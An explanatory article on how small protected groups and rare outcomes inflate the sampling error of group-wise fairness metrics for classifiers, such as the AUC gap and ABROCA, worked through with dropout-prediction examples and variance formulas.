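# How class imbalance and small groups add noise to group-wise fairness metrics

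## What is compared when a classifier is checked group by group?

A binary classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as students who will drop out and students who will stay. People who audit such models for fairness often ask whether a model works equally well for different protected groups, which are groups of people who share an attribute such as sex or ethnicity. To find out, they split test data with known outcomes by group, compute the same performance measure for each group, and look at the difference. Much of the research on how far that difference can be trusted comes from learning analytics, the field that studies data about students and their courses, so dropout prediction is the running example here.

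Suppose a university tests a dropout model on 1,000 students from a majority group, 100 of whom dropped out, and 10 students from a minority group, one of whom did. Dropping out is the "positive" outcome, as in a positive medical test. The share of positives in a group is its outcome prevalence, which is 10% in both groups here. Class imbalance means that the prevalence is far from one half. The class counts are the numbers of positives and negatives in each group, which are 100 and 900 in the majority group and one and nine in the minority group.

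A group of ten students is realistic. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, started their simulations of fairness audits at groups of ten because some published audits use ten as the cut-off for including a group. One audit they discuss had 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students and 831 white students.

### From scores to a curve

The model gives each student a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of dropping out. Someone then has to pick a threshold, and the university flags every student who scores above it. The choice of threshold depends on what the university plans to do for flagged students. A low threshold is fine for sending a reminder email, which costs almost nothing, but weekly hours with a counsellor are expensive, so the threshold should be high.

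At any given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of students who dropped out that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of students who stayed that the model flags. Lowering the threshold flags more students, so both rates rise or stay the same.

Suppose the ten minority students have scores of 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41, 0.33, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.08, and the one who dropped out scored 0.77. A threshold of 0.80 flags two students, both of whom stayed, so the true positive rate is 0 and the false positive rate is 2/9, or 0.22. A threshold of 0.50 flags five students, including the dropout, so the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 4/9, or 0.44.

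The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. In this group, the true positive rate stays at 0 until the false positive rate reaches 0.22, then jumps to 1 and stays there, because a single dropout allows only one upward step. The majority's curve has up to 100 small steps and looks smooth.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarises the curve in one number. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. For the ten students, the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The AUC is a threshold-free measure, meaning it can be calculated from the scores without choosing a threshold, so it suits a university that hasn't yet decided between emails and counsellors.

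### What the AUC counts

The area has a plainer meaning, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists. Take one diseased and one healthy patient at random. The AUC is the probability that the reader of the scans rated the diseased one as more suspicious. To estimate it from a sample, pair every positive with every negative, give each pair 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and take the average:

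AUC = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of positives × number of negatives)

The result depends only on the order of the scores, and the equivalence holds whatever shape their distribution has.

One student's score can change the minority group's AUC considerably because the group has only nine pairs, formed from one positive and nine negatives. The dropout outscores seven of the nine students who stayed, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Leaving ties aside, it can only be a multiple of 1/9. If the second student had scored 0.76 instead of 0.84, the dropout would have moved up one place and the AUC would have risen by 0.11 to 0.89. The majority group has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs, so the same swap there would change the AUC by about 0.00001.

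The number of pairs depends on how many people are in each class, as well as on the group's total size. If five of the ten minority students had dropped out, there would be 25 pairs and each swap would change the AUC by 0.04. The overlap between pairs also matters. Hanley and McNeil point out that the comparisons are not independent, and the ten students are an extreme case because all nine pairs contain the same dropout. If that student were replaced by another dropout whom the model found easy or hard to classify, the AUC could land anywhere from 0 to 1. In the majority group, a single dropout appears in only 1% of the pairs.

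Researchers often recommend the AUC for its robustness to imbalanced data, but this robustness applies only to where the estimates centre, not to how widely they scatter. Both rates on the ROC curve are shares within a class, so making positives rarer does not in itself push the AUC up or down, as it does with plain accuracy (a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate for both groups here). But rare positives still leave few cases from which to estimate the true positive rate, so the AUC estimates can scatter widely.

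A group with no positives has no positive-negative pairs and therefore no AUC. This is one reason audits set conditions for including a group. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of neural networks that predict students' answers from their earlier ones, includes a group only if it has at least 20 students, at least 200 recorded interactions, and both outcomes.

### The AUC gap, and why some researchers wanted something else

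The AUC gap is the AUC of the smaller group minus the AUC of the comparison group, so a negative gap means that the model ranks the smaller group's members less well. If the comparison group's AUC is 0.80, the ten students give a gap of −0.02. With the one changed score, the gap becomes +0.09, and an auditor would report that the model favours the smaller group. Without ties, the gap in this sample could not be exactly zero, because the students' AUC must be a multiple of 1/9 and 0.80 is not.

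Conventions differ between papers. Choi and colleagues subtract in the same direction, target group minus everyone else. *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias* (Lee, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) uses "AUC Gap" for the absolute difference between the highest and lowest AUC among any number of groups. This gap is never negative, and it doesn't show which group has the lowest AUC unless the separate AUCs are reported with it.

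Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, raised another objection to subtracting one group's AUC from another's. The groups' ROC curves can cross, so that the model does better for one group in one part of the graph and better for the other elsewhere. These differences cancel in the AUC gap.

A sketch in numbers shows how. Imagine unlimited data, so that chance plays no part, and let each group's curve consist of straight lines between these points:

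| False positive rate | True positive rate, majority | True positive rate, minority | Minority minus majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each curve has an area of 0.70 under it, so the AUC gap is zero. But if the university can tolerate flagging one in five of the students who stay, the model finds 60% of the majority's dropouts and only 40% of the minority's. If it can tolerate flagging two in five, the model finds 70% of the majority's dropouts and 80% of the minority's. The majority's curve is higher to the left of the point where the curves cross, and the minority's is higher to the right. The curves enclose a triangle of area 0.033 on each side, and subtracting one AUC from the other cancels these areas.

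Gardner and colleagues proposed to add them instead. Their measure is the Absolute Between-ROC Area, or ABROCA:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_b(t) − ROC_c(t)| dt

Here ROC_b is the curve of the baseline group (usually the majority), ROC_c is the curve of the comparison group, and t is the false positive rate. In the sketch, ABROCA is 0.033 + 0.033 ≈ 0.067. ABROCA equals the absolute AUC gap when the curves don't cross and is larger when they do.

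The 2019 paper uses t for the decision threshold as well, but the integral gives the area between the curves only if t is the false positive rate. The paper also gives the practical range of ABROCA as 0.5 to 1, which must be a mistake. Two curves that both do at least as well as guessing lie in a triangle of area 0.5, so the area between them can't exceed that. The paper reports values from 0.013 to 0.043 for five models on one online business course.

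The case for ABROCA is strongest when nobody yet knows which threshold will apply, which Gardner and colleagues regard as normal in education. It is weaker when the university has already chosen a threshold, because much of the area may then come from thresholds that no one will ever use. Gardner and colleagues allow for this by letting the integral run over a restricted range. Taking absolute values also removes the direction of the difference. They chose this because their definition also counts a model as unfair if it works better for the minority, but an auditor who wants to know which group the model works worse for has to go back to the curves. A low ABROCA also doesn't show that a model performs well. Gardner and colleagues note that mixing random noise into a group's predictions can bring ABROCA down to zero, but this worsens performance.

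The AUC gap and ABROCA also miss some differences between groups, because each group's curve depends only on how the model orders people within that group. Adding 0.05 to every minority student's score changes neither curve, but under a common threshold the university may then flag more minority students who were going to stay. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) criticize AUCs computed within groups in clinical prediction for not capturing whether the model ranks people equitably across groups. For the same reason, a row in the table above compares the groups at equal false positive rates, which may require a different threshold in each group.

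### The true gap and its estimate

With unlimited data from both groups, the difference between their AUCs would be the true gap. Hanley and McNeil likewise define the "true" area as the one an infinite sample would yield. An audit has only a limited sample, so it can only estimate the gap. Choi and colleagues give an example from a 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues, who compared detectors of self-regulated learning across ethnic groups. One detector had an AUC of 0.81 for Hispanic/Latinx students and 0.80 for white students, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that it performed "somewhat" better for the Hispanic/Latinx students. The study had 72 students, 18 of them Hispanic/Latinx, and a different 18 might well have reversed the order.

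Sampling error is the difference between an estimate and the true value that arises from which people happen to be in the sample. An auditor can't observe it in a single audit, but a researcher can in a simulation, where the true value is set in advance. Choi and colleagues simulated a case close to the ten students: a group of ten with a prevalence of 10%, and a model with an AUC of 0.9 for everyone, so that the true gap was zero. Over 100 repetitions, the middle 90% of the estimated gaps ranged from −0.339 to 0.121. An auditor who drew one sample from the low end would report a severe failure in a model that performs equally well for both groups.

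The standard error is the typical size of this error. Hanley and McNeil analyze one reader's ratings of CT scans from 109 patients, 51 of them abnormal and 58 normal. The AUC was 0.893 and its standard error 0.032, so the AUC from another sample of that size would typically miss the true value by about 0.03. Their formula uses the AUC, the class counts, and two probabilities about how triples of patients rank. The standard error of a gap combines the errors of both groups, and when one group is far smaller, it contributes most of the error.

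The word "bias" can be confusing here because it has two largely unrelated meanings. In the fairness literature, a biased model performs unequally across groups. In statistics, a biased estimator is one whose average over many samples differs from the true value. Gardner and colleagues use bias, unfairness and discrimination interchangeably and set the statistical meaning aside in a footnote. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* uses the fairness sense in its subtitle ("demographic bias") and the statistical sense in its methods, where it calls resampled values of ABROCA "upward-biased near zero".

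A fair model can look unfair because the measure is statistically biased, but even a statistically unbiased measure can be far off in any one sample. The AUC computed from pairs is statistically unbiased, so its errors average out over many audits, but a university that runs only one audit can still get a large error. ABROCA can't go below zero, so when two groups' true curves coincide, its errors are never negative and don't average out.

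A statistical test checks whether sampling error alone could plausibly explain a result. Researchers assume the true gap is zero and calculate how often samples of this size would show a gap at least as large as the observed one. That probability is the p-value, and by convention they call a result significant when it is below 0.05. With only the ten students, no result could show at this threshold that the model ranks better than chance. If the model ranked them at random, the dropout would come first one time in ten, so even a perfect ranking, with an AUC of 1, has a p-value of 0.10.

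The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true gap of a given size. When power is low, a non-significant result is weak evidence that no gap exists, and Choi and colleagues warn against the common step from "no significant difference" to "no bias". Statisticians have long had workable tests for the difference between two AUCs, but ABROCA was introduced without one. Gardner and colleagues wrote that standard errors and significance tests could be derived from the known properties of ROC curves, but left the derivation to future work. Five years later, Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, still described ABROCA's statistical distribution as largely unknown, although the metric had become a popular measure of bias in their field.

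## How do group size and rare outcomes set the error of a group's AUC?

An auditor can work out the likely error of an AUC, unlike that of ABROCA, before collecting any data, because Hanley and McNeil's formula needs only an expected AUC and the class counts. Suppose a larger dropout audit has 1,000 students in the test data, 900 from the majority and 100 from the minority. A tenth of each group dropped out, so the minority has 10 dropouts and 90 students who stayed. The model's true AUC is 0.8 in both groups.

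### Why 900 pairs carry so little information

Ten dropouts and 90 stayers form 900 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the AUC would be √(A(1 − A)/900), where A is the true AUC. That gives 0.013, but the actual standard error is about 0.086.

The difference comes from the overlap between pairs, since each dropout appears in 90 of them. If one dropout has an unusually low score, perhaps because the data contain no trace of that student's reason for leaving, most of those 90 comparisons go wrong together. Hanley and McNeil's variance, whose general form they took from earlier work by Bamber, accounts for this overlap:

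Var(AUC) = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Both depend on how the scores are distributed. For planning, Hanley and McNeil chose a distribution that makes them simple functions of the AUC:

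Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

The three terms in the bracket come from taking one of the 900 pairs and working out how its result varies with every pair's result, including its own. The first term, A(1 − A), is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. Nine other pairs contain the same stayer with a different dropout. If two such results were independent, both would be correct with probability A². The actual probability is Q₁, and the excess, Q₁ − A², is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together. Another 89 pairs contain the same dropout with a different stayer, and for these the covariance is Q₂ − A². The remaining 801 pairs share nobody with the first pair and have zero covariance with it. Summing over all 900 pairs and dividing by 900² gives the formula.

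At an AUC of 0.8, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. If a dropout has outscored one random stayer, the chance that they outscore another rises from 0.80 to 0.711/0.80, or 0.89. For the minority group, the terms in the bracket are 0.16, 0.24 and 6.33, which add up to 6.73. Dividing by 900 gives a variance of 0.0075 and a standard error of 0.086. Pairs that share a dropout account for 94% of the variance.

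The 900 pairs give about the same precision as 21 independent pairs. Hanley and McNeil made a similar comparison for their CT scans. Their 109 scans form 2,958 pairs, but about 100 separate pairs, with each scan used once, would give the same precision. Reusing scans still helps, because 100 separate pairs would require 200 scans.

### The rarer class sets the limit

Unless a class is tiny, A(1 − A) is small next to the other terms, and n₁ − 1 and n₀ − 1 are close to n₁ and n₀. Cancelling them against the denominator leaves

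Var(AUC) ≈ (Q₁ − A²)/n₀ + (Q₂ − A²)/n₁

At an AUC of 0.8 this is 0.027/n₀ + 0.071/n₁. It has one term for each class, divided by the number of people in that class, and no longer includes the number of pairs. For the minority group, the 90 stayers contribute 0.0003 and the 10 dropouts contribute 0.0071.

An auditor who can find more minority students should therefore look for dropouts. Ten more dropouts would lower the standard error from 0.0865 to 0.062, while ten more stayers would lower it only to 0.0863. Even unlimited stayers would lower it only to 0.084, because the ten dropouts would still be a small sample of those the model might have faced. In the earlier example with one dropout and nine stayers, the formula gives a standard error of 0.28, more than half the distance between the AUC of guessing (0.5) and that of a perfect ranking (1).

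Both class counts have to quadruple for the standard error to halve. The error also shrinks as the AUC rises. With 10 dropouts and 90 stayers, the standard error is 0.096 at an AUC of 0.7 and 0.066 at 0.9.

Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013), in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, derived the same structure from analysis of variance. They treated the pairs as a table with a row for every healthy patient and a column for every diseased one, and split the variance into parts for rows, columns and their interaction. The row and column parts shrink as their respective classes grow, and the interaction part shrinks as the number of pairs grows. They then simulated studies with one, three or nine healthy patients per diseased patient, 10,000 times for each setting. On average, the estimated standard errors matched the actual scatter of the AUCs at all three ratios, so imbalance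 alone doesn't make the calculation unreliable. But even their smallest samples had 55 diseased patients, several times the number of positives in many small protected groups.

### Four audits with 1,000 students each

The two groups consist of different people, so their sampling errors are independent and the variances add up:

SE(AUC gap) = √[Var(AUC of the smaller group) + Var(AUC of the comparison group)]

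The table applies Hanley and McNeil's formula to four audits with 1,000 students each. The true AUC is 0.8 for every group, so the true gap is zero. Class counts are listed as positives / negatives. In rows with groups of equal size, either group can count as the smaller one.

| Group sizes | Prevalence | Class counts, comparison group | Class counts, smaller group | SE, comparison group | SE, smaller group | SE of the AUC gap |
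|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 50% | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 900 and 100 | 50% | 450 / 450 | 50 / 50 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 500 and 500 | 10% | 50 / 450 | 50 / 450 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.054 |
| 900 and 100 | 10% | 90 / 810 | 10 / 90 | 0.029 | 0.086 | 0.091 |

An uneven split or a rare outcome alone multiplies the standard error of the gap by 1.7 to 1.9, and the two together multiply it by more than three. In the last audit, if the model were equally good for both groups, about one sample in three would still show a gap of more than 0.09 in either direction. An audit of 1,000 students can therefore be imprecise if only 10 of them are dropouts from the smaller group.

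The smaller group accounts for about 90% of the variance in both audits with a 900/100 split. Doubling the larger group in the last row to 1,800 students would lower the standard error only from 0.091 to 0.089.

### The score model behind the formula

The expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ come from a negative exponential model, which assumes that higher scores are steadily rarer in both classes, with a longer tail for the positives. At an AUC of 0.8, the positives' average score is four times the negatives'. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so real scores only need to fit these distributions after some order-preserving rescaling.

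Hanley and McNeil chose the exponential model for its simple algebra, after comparing it with normal and gamma distributions. The standard error hardly changed, and for AUCs of 0.8 or more the exponential model gave slightly larger values, which they considered a safe error. The choice also made little difference for their CT scan ratings, where counting Q₁ and Q₂ directly gave a standard error of 0.032, the exponential model gave 0.031, and a fitted normal model gave 0.030.

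However, the scans were split almost evenly between the classes, and the choice of model matters more when one class is rare. Suppose the university predicts who will stay instead of who will drop out, and reverses the scores. The minority group now has 90 positives and 10 negatives. This changes neither the AUC nor its actual scatter, but the standard error from the formula falls from 0.086 to 0.059. If the scores in both classes followed normal curves of equal width, the standard error would be 0.073 whichever outcome was labelled positive.

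Part of the pattern in the table comes from this assumption. With normal curves, the four standard errors of the gap are 0.028, 0.046, 0.046 and 0.077. The middle two audits tie because they contain the same four class counts, 50, 50, 450 and 450, arranged differently. In one, the two small classes are the minority's dropouts and stayers, and in the other they are the dropouts of each group. The exponential model gives the second arrangement a larger standard error because it weights the positives more heavily. The last audit is the least precise by a wide margin under both models.

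DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, avoided the need for a score model. Their estimator gives each positive a value v, the share of negatives that it outscores, and each negative a value w, the share of positives that outscore it, with ties counting half. The variance comes from how widely these values spread:

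Var(AUC) = Σ(v − AUC)² / [n₁(n₁ − 1)] + Σ(w − AUC)² / [n₀(n₀ − 1)]

Statisticians call these shares placements. The method's simple structure makes it easy to see what determines the sampling error, as *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* (1997) points out. If all the dropouts outscore about the same share of stayers, another sample of dropouts would give much the same AUC, but if some outscore nearly all the stayers and others almost none, the AUC depends heavily on which dropouts are in the sample.

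If the student with a score of 0.33 in the earlier ten-student example had dropped out as well as the one with 0.77, there would be two dropouts and eight stayers. The dropout with 0.77 outscores six stayers and the one with 0.33 outscores three, so their placements are 0.75 and 0.375, and the AUC is the average, 0.5625. The dropouts' part of the variance is (0.1875² + 0.1875²)/2 = 0.035. Three stayers score below both dropouts, three score below only one, and two score below neither, which makes the stayers' part 0.022. The two parts add up to 0.057, so the standard error is √0.057, or 0.24.

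This estimator gives the same result whichever outcome counts as positive. In *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025) proved that, without ties, it gives exactly the same interval as an approach by Sen. Researchers had treated the two as different methods and compared them.

DeLong's estimator has a drawback in small groups, where it must estimate the spread of the scores from the same few people. With two dropouts, the larger part of the variance is estimated from only two numbers. With one dropout, n₁ − 1 is zero and the calculation fails. If the model happens to rank a small group perfectly, every placement equals 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, which is too optimistic. Hanley and McNeil's formula also gives zero for an observed AUC of 1. For planning, an auditor can enter an expected AUC instead, and the formula then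 works for any class counts.

Both methods assume that cases are independent. In the audit behind *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, each case was a student's answer to a single question, and answers from the same student tend to be similar. Two hundred answers from 20 students therefore carry less information than answers from 200 different students, so the researchers resampled whole students to estimate the uncertainty.

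### What "robust to class imbalance" means

*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) treats the AUC as the measure to use when positives are rare, and presents a method for training classifiers to maximize it in uses such as fraud detection and medical care. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on imbalanced classification, instead advises against the AUC because the abundant negatives may dominate it and make it misleading.

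The AUC gives the positives as a whole the same weight as the negatives as a whole, however few positives there are. In a group of 10 dropouts and 90 stayers, each dropout therefore has nine times the weight of each stayer. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes it as known that computing the AUC is equivalent to drawing cases from a population in which the two classes are equally common. The expected AUC therefore stays the same when prevalence changes, as long as the scores within each class keep their distributions.

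Real groups may not meet that condition. If only students in severe difficulty drop out in one group, while many in another leave for a job offer, the first group's dropouts may be easier to recognise. Its AUC will then be higher, and its prevalence may well be lower, but the lower prevalence doesn't cause the higher AUC.

Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) examined the precision of AUC estimates in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, using simulations based on real health records. They started with about 3.1 million mental health visits, one per patient, of which 0.92% were followed by self-harm within 90 days. From these they generated data sets of 5,000 to 1,000,000 visits with event rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%, repeating each combination of size and rate 2,500 times. They trained three kinds of model on each data set and estimated the AUC by cross-validation,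 in which a model learns from nine tenths of the data and makes predictions for the remaining tenth, in rotation. They compared these estimates with the models' average performance on 1.6 million new cases.

The error depended on the number of events, not on the event rate. Minus and colleagues therefore define the effective sample size for the AUC as the smaller of the two class counts. By that measure, 5,000 visits at 0.92% and 10,000 visits at 0.46% are equally informative, since both contain about 46 events. In their smallest setting, with about 23 events, some of the ten parts occasionally contained no events, and the researchers had to leave those parts out.

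The journal version of *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) reports near-zero bias in the AUC at 1,000 events, while the preprint reports that the bias had effectively vanished by about 1,800. Neither figure is a minimum for a fairness audit, because the simulations retrained the models on every data set, so a shortage of events harmed both the models and the measurement. An audit usually tests a finished model on separate data, where the AUC has no such bias and only its scatter matters. With 1,000 positives, many more negatives and an AUC of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.008, which is smaller than most audits need.

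Concern about the AUC under imbalance is justified when it is about a model's usefulness. In the simulations by Minus and colleagues, one type of model trained on a million visits had an AUC of 0.847 at the lowest event rate and 0.830 at the highest. Of the visits above its threshold for the riskiest 5%, 4.8% preceded self-harm at the lowest rate and 15.0% at the highest. This threefold difference would matter to a clinic that has to follow up every flagged patient, but the AUC does not reflect it.

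*VAE-Inf* uses the area under the precision-recall curve to deal with this, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. This is a reasonable way to compare models on a single data set, but it creates a new problem when comparing groups, because precision depends on prevalence. According to *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for checking models by subgroup, precision-recall curves from samples with different prevalences are not meaningfully comparable.

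### A rule of thumb from health AI

Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, compared 12 models on many prediction tasks and wanted to exclude tasks with too few cases. They used a simple rule:

SE(AUC) ≲ 1/(2√N), where N is the count of the rarer class

The rule treats the sample as N independent pairs, where N is the number of cases in the rarer class. If the AUC is A, each pair has variance A(1 − A), which is at most ¼, so the standard error of the AUC is at most 1/(2√N). This limit is 0.041 for N = 150 and 0.079 for N = 40. Pollet and McDermott required at least 150 cases in the rarer class for tasks they generated at random, but accepted 40 for clinically meaningful tasks, whose narrower definitions often leave fewer patients.

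They present the rule as a heuristic for selecting tasks, not as an exact confidence interval, and note that the variance depends on both class counts and on the distribution of the scores. For the ten minority dropouts, the rule gives 0.158, nearly twice the 0.086 from Hanley and McNeil's formula. The rule's value is higher because it assumes an AUC of 0.5, where the estimate is least precise, and because it compares each dropout with only one stayer, although the data include 90.

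With independent cases and fixed class counts, the rule gives an upper bound on the AUC's error. Matching each dropout at random with a different stayer gives N independent pairs, and the share ranked correctly has variance A(1 − A)/N. The AUC is the average of that share over all possible matchings, and averaging can't increase the variance.

With N positives and an AUC of A, the standard error can reach √[A(1 − A)/N] if the model fails to recognize one kind of positive. Suppose it typically scores eight in ten dropouts above every stayer and the other two below every stayer. The true AUC is still 0.8, but the standard error for the minority group is 0.126, because the measured AUC depends on how many of the group's ten dropouts are the kind the model misses. Fairness audits are meant to find this kind of failure, and it is also where Hanley and McNeil's formula most understates the error.

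### When the class counts are themselves random

So far the minority group has had exactly 10 dropouts, but a university that puts 100 minority students into its test data can't choose how many of them are dropouts. Kampf and colleagues point out that most confidence intervals for the AUC, including DeLong's, treat the class counts as fixed, although in practice researchers often control only the total sample size.

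If each of the 100 students has a 10% chance of dropping out, the number of dropouts averages ten and lies between 5 and 15 in about 94% of samples. The standard error of the minority's AUC is 0.121 with five dropouts and 0.071 with 15. Having five fewer dropouts than average raises the error more than having five extra lowers it, so the typical error over all possible samples is larger than the error at the average count. It is 0.091 instead of 0.086 for the minority's AUC, and 0.096 instead of 0.091 for the gap in the last row of the table. A group of ten students with the same 10% risk has a 35% chance of containing no dropouts, in which case its AUC can't be calculated.

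This extra uncertainty matters when a university is planning an audit. Once the outcomes are known, the auditor can put the actual class counts into the formula. Kampf and colleagues derived intervals that treat the counts as random and compared them with DeLong's in simulations. With 2,000 test cases, the two kinds of interval had almost the same average length, 0.0428 and 0.0429. With 20 test cases, the new intervals were much shorter and missed the true AUC far more often, so they offer small groups no advantage over DeLong's.

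## Why is the area between two ROC curves above zero when there is no bias?

ABROCA counts every distance between the two ROC curves as positive, so its sampling errors can't cancel out over many audits as they do in the AUC gap. ABROCA is therefore above zero in almost every audit of a fair model.

In the smallest possible audit, each group has one student who dropped out and one who stayed. Suppose the true AUC is 0.8 in both groups. Each group's measured AUC is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The AUC gap is 0 in 68% of audits, +1 in 16% and −1 in 16%, so it averages zero. Whenever the two AUCs differ, one curve runs along the top of the graph and the other along the bottom, so ABROCA, the area between them, is 1. This happens in 32% of audits and ABROCA is 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.32. A measure's chance level is the value it typically takes when the true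 gap is zero.

With more students, ABROCA can be well above zero even if the two measured AUCs are equal. Suppose each group has two dropouts and two stayers. In one group the dropouts have the highest and lowest scores, and in the other they have the two middle scores. Both AUCs are 0.5. The first group's curve stays at a height of 0.5, while the second group's is at 0 up to a false positive rate of 0.5 and at 1 beyond it. The curves are 0.5 apart everywhere, so ABROCA is 0.5 and the AUC gap is 0. The same model could easily produce both orderings.

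Let a be the area between the curves where the minority's is higher, and b the area where the majority's is higher. The AUC gap is a − b and ABROCA is a + b, so ABROCA equals the absolute AUC gap plus twice the smaller area. When Choi and colleagues simulated their group of ten with a true AUC of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the middle 90% of the AUC gaps ran from −0.561 to 0.404, so the direction of the gap was uncertain. ABROCA values from the same samples would all be positive.

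The area between two ROC curves is a distance between two distributions, and it is almost always positive even without bias because two samples from one population almost never have identical distributions. The height of an ROC curve at a false positive rate of t is the share of positives who outscore at least 1 − t of the negatives, so the curve describes how the positives' ranks among the negatives are distributed. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that ROC curves and cumulative distribution functions correspond one to one. Pérez Fernández, Martínez Camblor and colleagues (2018), in *nsROC*, also treat the comparison of two ROC curves as a comparison of two distributions, and their software offers several distances for it.

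### Deriving an approximate chance level

The chance level depends on how far apart the two measured curves typically are at each false positive rate. Koopmeiners and Feng (2011), in *Asymptotic properties of the sequential empirical ROC, PPV and NPV curves*, give a large-sample formula for the variance of one measured curve, extending earlier work by Hsieh and Turnbull. Once all the data are in, it reduces to

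Var[measured height at t] ≈ R(t)[1 − R(t)]/n₁ + R′(t)² · t(1 − t)/n₀

Here R(t) is the height of the true curve at a false positive rate of t, R′(t) is its slope there, n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives.

The formula has one term for each class. Suppose a balanced audit of 1,000 students has 250 dropouts and 250 stayers in each group. If the true AUC is 0.8 and scores are normally distributed, the model finds 64% of all dropouts at a false positive rate of 0.20. The 250 dropouts are a random sample, so the share found among them has a standard deviation of 0.030. The sampled stayers determine the threshold. If it flags exactly 20% of them, the share it flags among all stayers varies around 20% with a standard deviation of 0.025. Multiplying this horizontal error by the slope of the ROC curve gives the vertical error. As Gneiting and Vogel note, the slope is the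 ratio of how common a score is among positives to how common it is among negatives. It is 1.34 at this point, so the stayers contribute 0.034. The two errors are independent, and together they give the height of one group's curve a standard deviation of 0.046 at this point.

The variances of the two groups add up, so the difference between the curves has a standard deviation of 0.064. If the true difference is zero and the errors are roughly normal, the average absolute difference is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. At this false positive rate the curves are therefore about 0.051 apart on average. Integrating over all false positive rates gives the mean of ABROCA:

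Mean ABROCA with no true gap ≈ 0.80 × ∫₀¹ SD(t) dt

SD(t) is the standard deviation of the difference between the curves at t. Neighbouring points on a curve tend to rise and fall together, but this doesn't affect the mean area, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the parts are correlated.

If scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both classes, Gneiting and Vogel's formulas give R(t) = Φ(μ + Φ⁻¹(t)) and AUC = Φ(μ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and μ is the difference between the class means in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.8 corresponds to μ = 1.19. The table compares the balanced audit with one of the same size with a 900/100 split and 10% prevalence in both groups.

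| False positive rate | True positive rate | Average distance between curves, balanced audit | Average distance between curves, uneven audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.064 | 0.142 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.051 | 0.137 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.011 | 0.039 |

In the uneven audit, the share of dropouts that the model finds typically differs by 14 percentage points between the two groups at a false positive rate of 0.20, although the model is equally good for both. The minority's ten dropouts account for about 80% of the variance at that point.

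The curves are furthest apart at low false positive rates. In the balanced audit, half of the mean ABROCA comes from false positive rates below 0.28. A university that wants to offer weekly counselling would choose its threshold in this range. An auditor can restrict ABROCA to this range, as Gardner and colleagues allow, but it is also the noisiest part of the graph.

With N balanced test cases and an AUC of 0.8, the integral gives a chance level of about 0.98/√N. That is 0.098 for 100 test cases, 0.044 for 500 and 0.031 for 1,000. Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 9,500 balanced cases. The uneven audit of 1,000 students has a chance level of about 0.085, almost three times that of the balanced one. If only the groups or only the outcomes are uneven, the chance level is 0.051.

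These values are all about 1.1 times the standard error of the AUC gap under the same normal model, so they can be estimated quickly from that standard error. The absolute AUC gap also has a chance level above zero, because it too ignores the sign of the difference, but that level is only 0.80 times the standard error. ABROCA's chance level is nearly 40% higher because the measured curves cross at random.

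These figures are approximate. The variance formula assumes large samples and doesn't cover the ends of the graph, where the slope of the true curve can grow without limit. A curve based on ten dropouts moves in steps of 0.1, which a normal distribution describes only roughly. When groups are tiny, the formula can overstate the chance level considerably. For the audit with four students, it gives 0.49, but the exact value is 0.32.

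### Comparing models with different AUCs

The chance level also depends on how good the model is. With 1,000 balanced test cases, it is 0.040 for a model that guesses at random, 0.031 at an AUC of 0.8 and 0.022 at 0.9. So if two models are both fair, the weaker one will tend to have the higher ABROCA on the same data.

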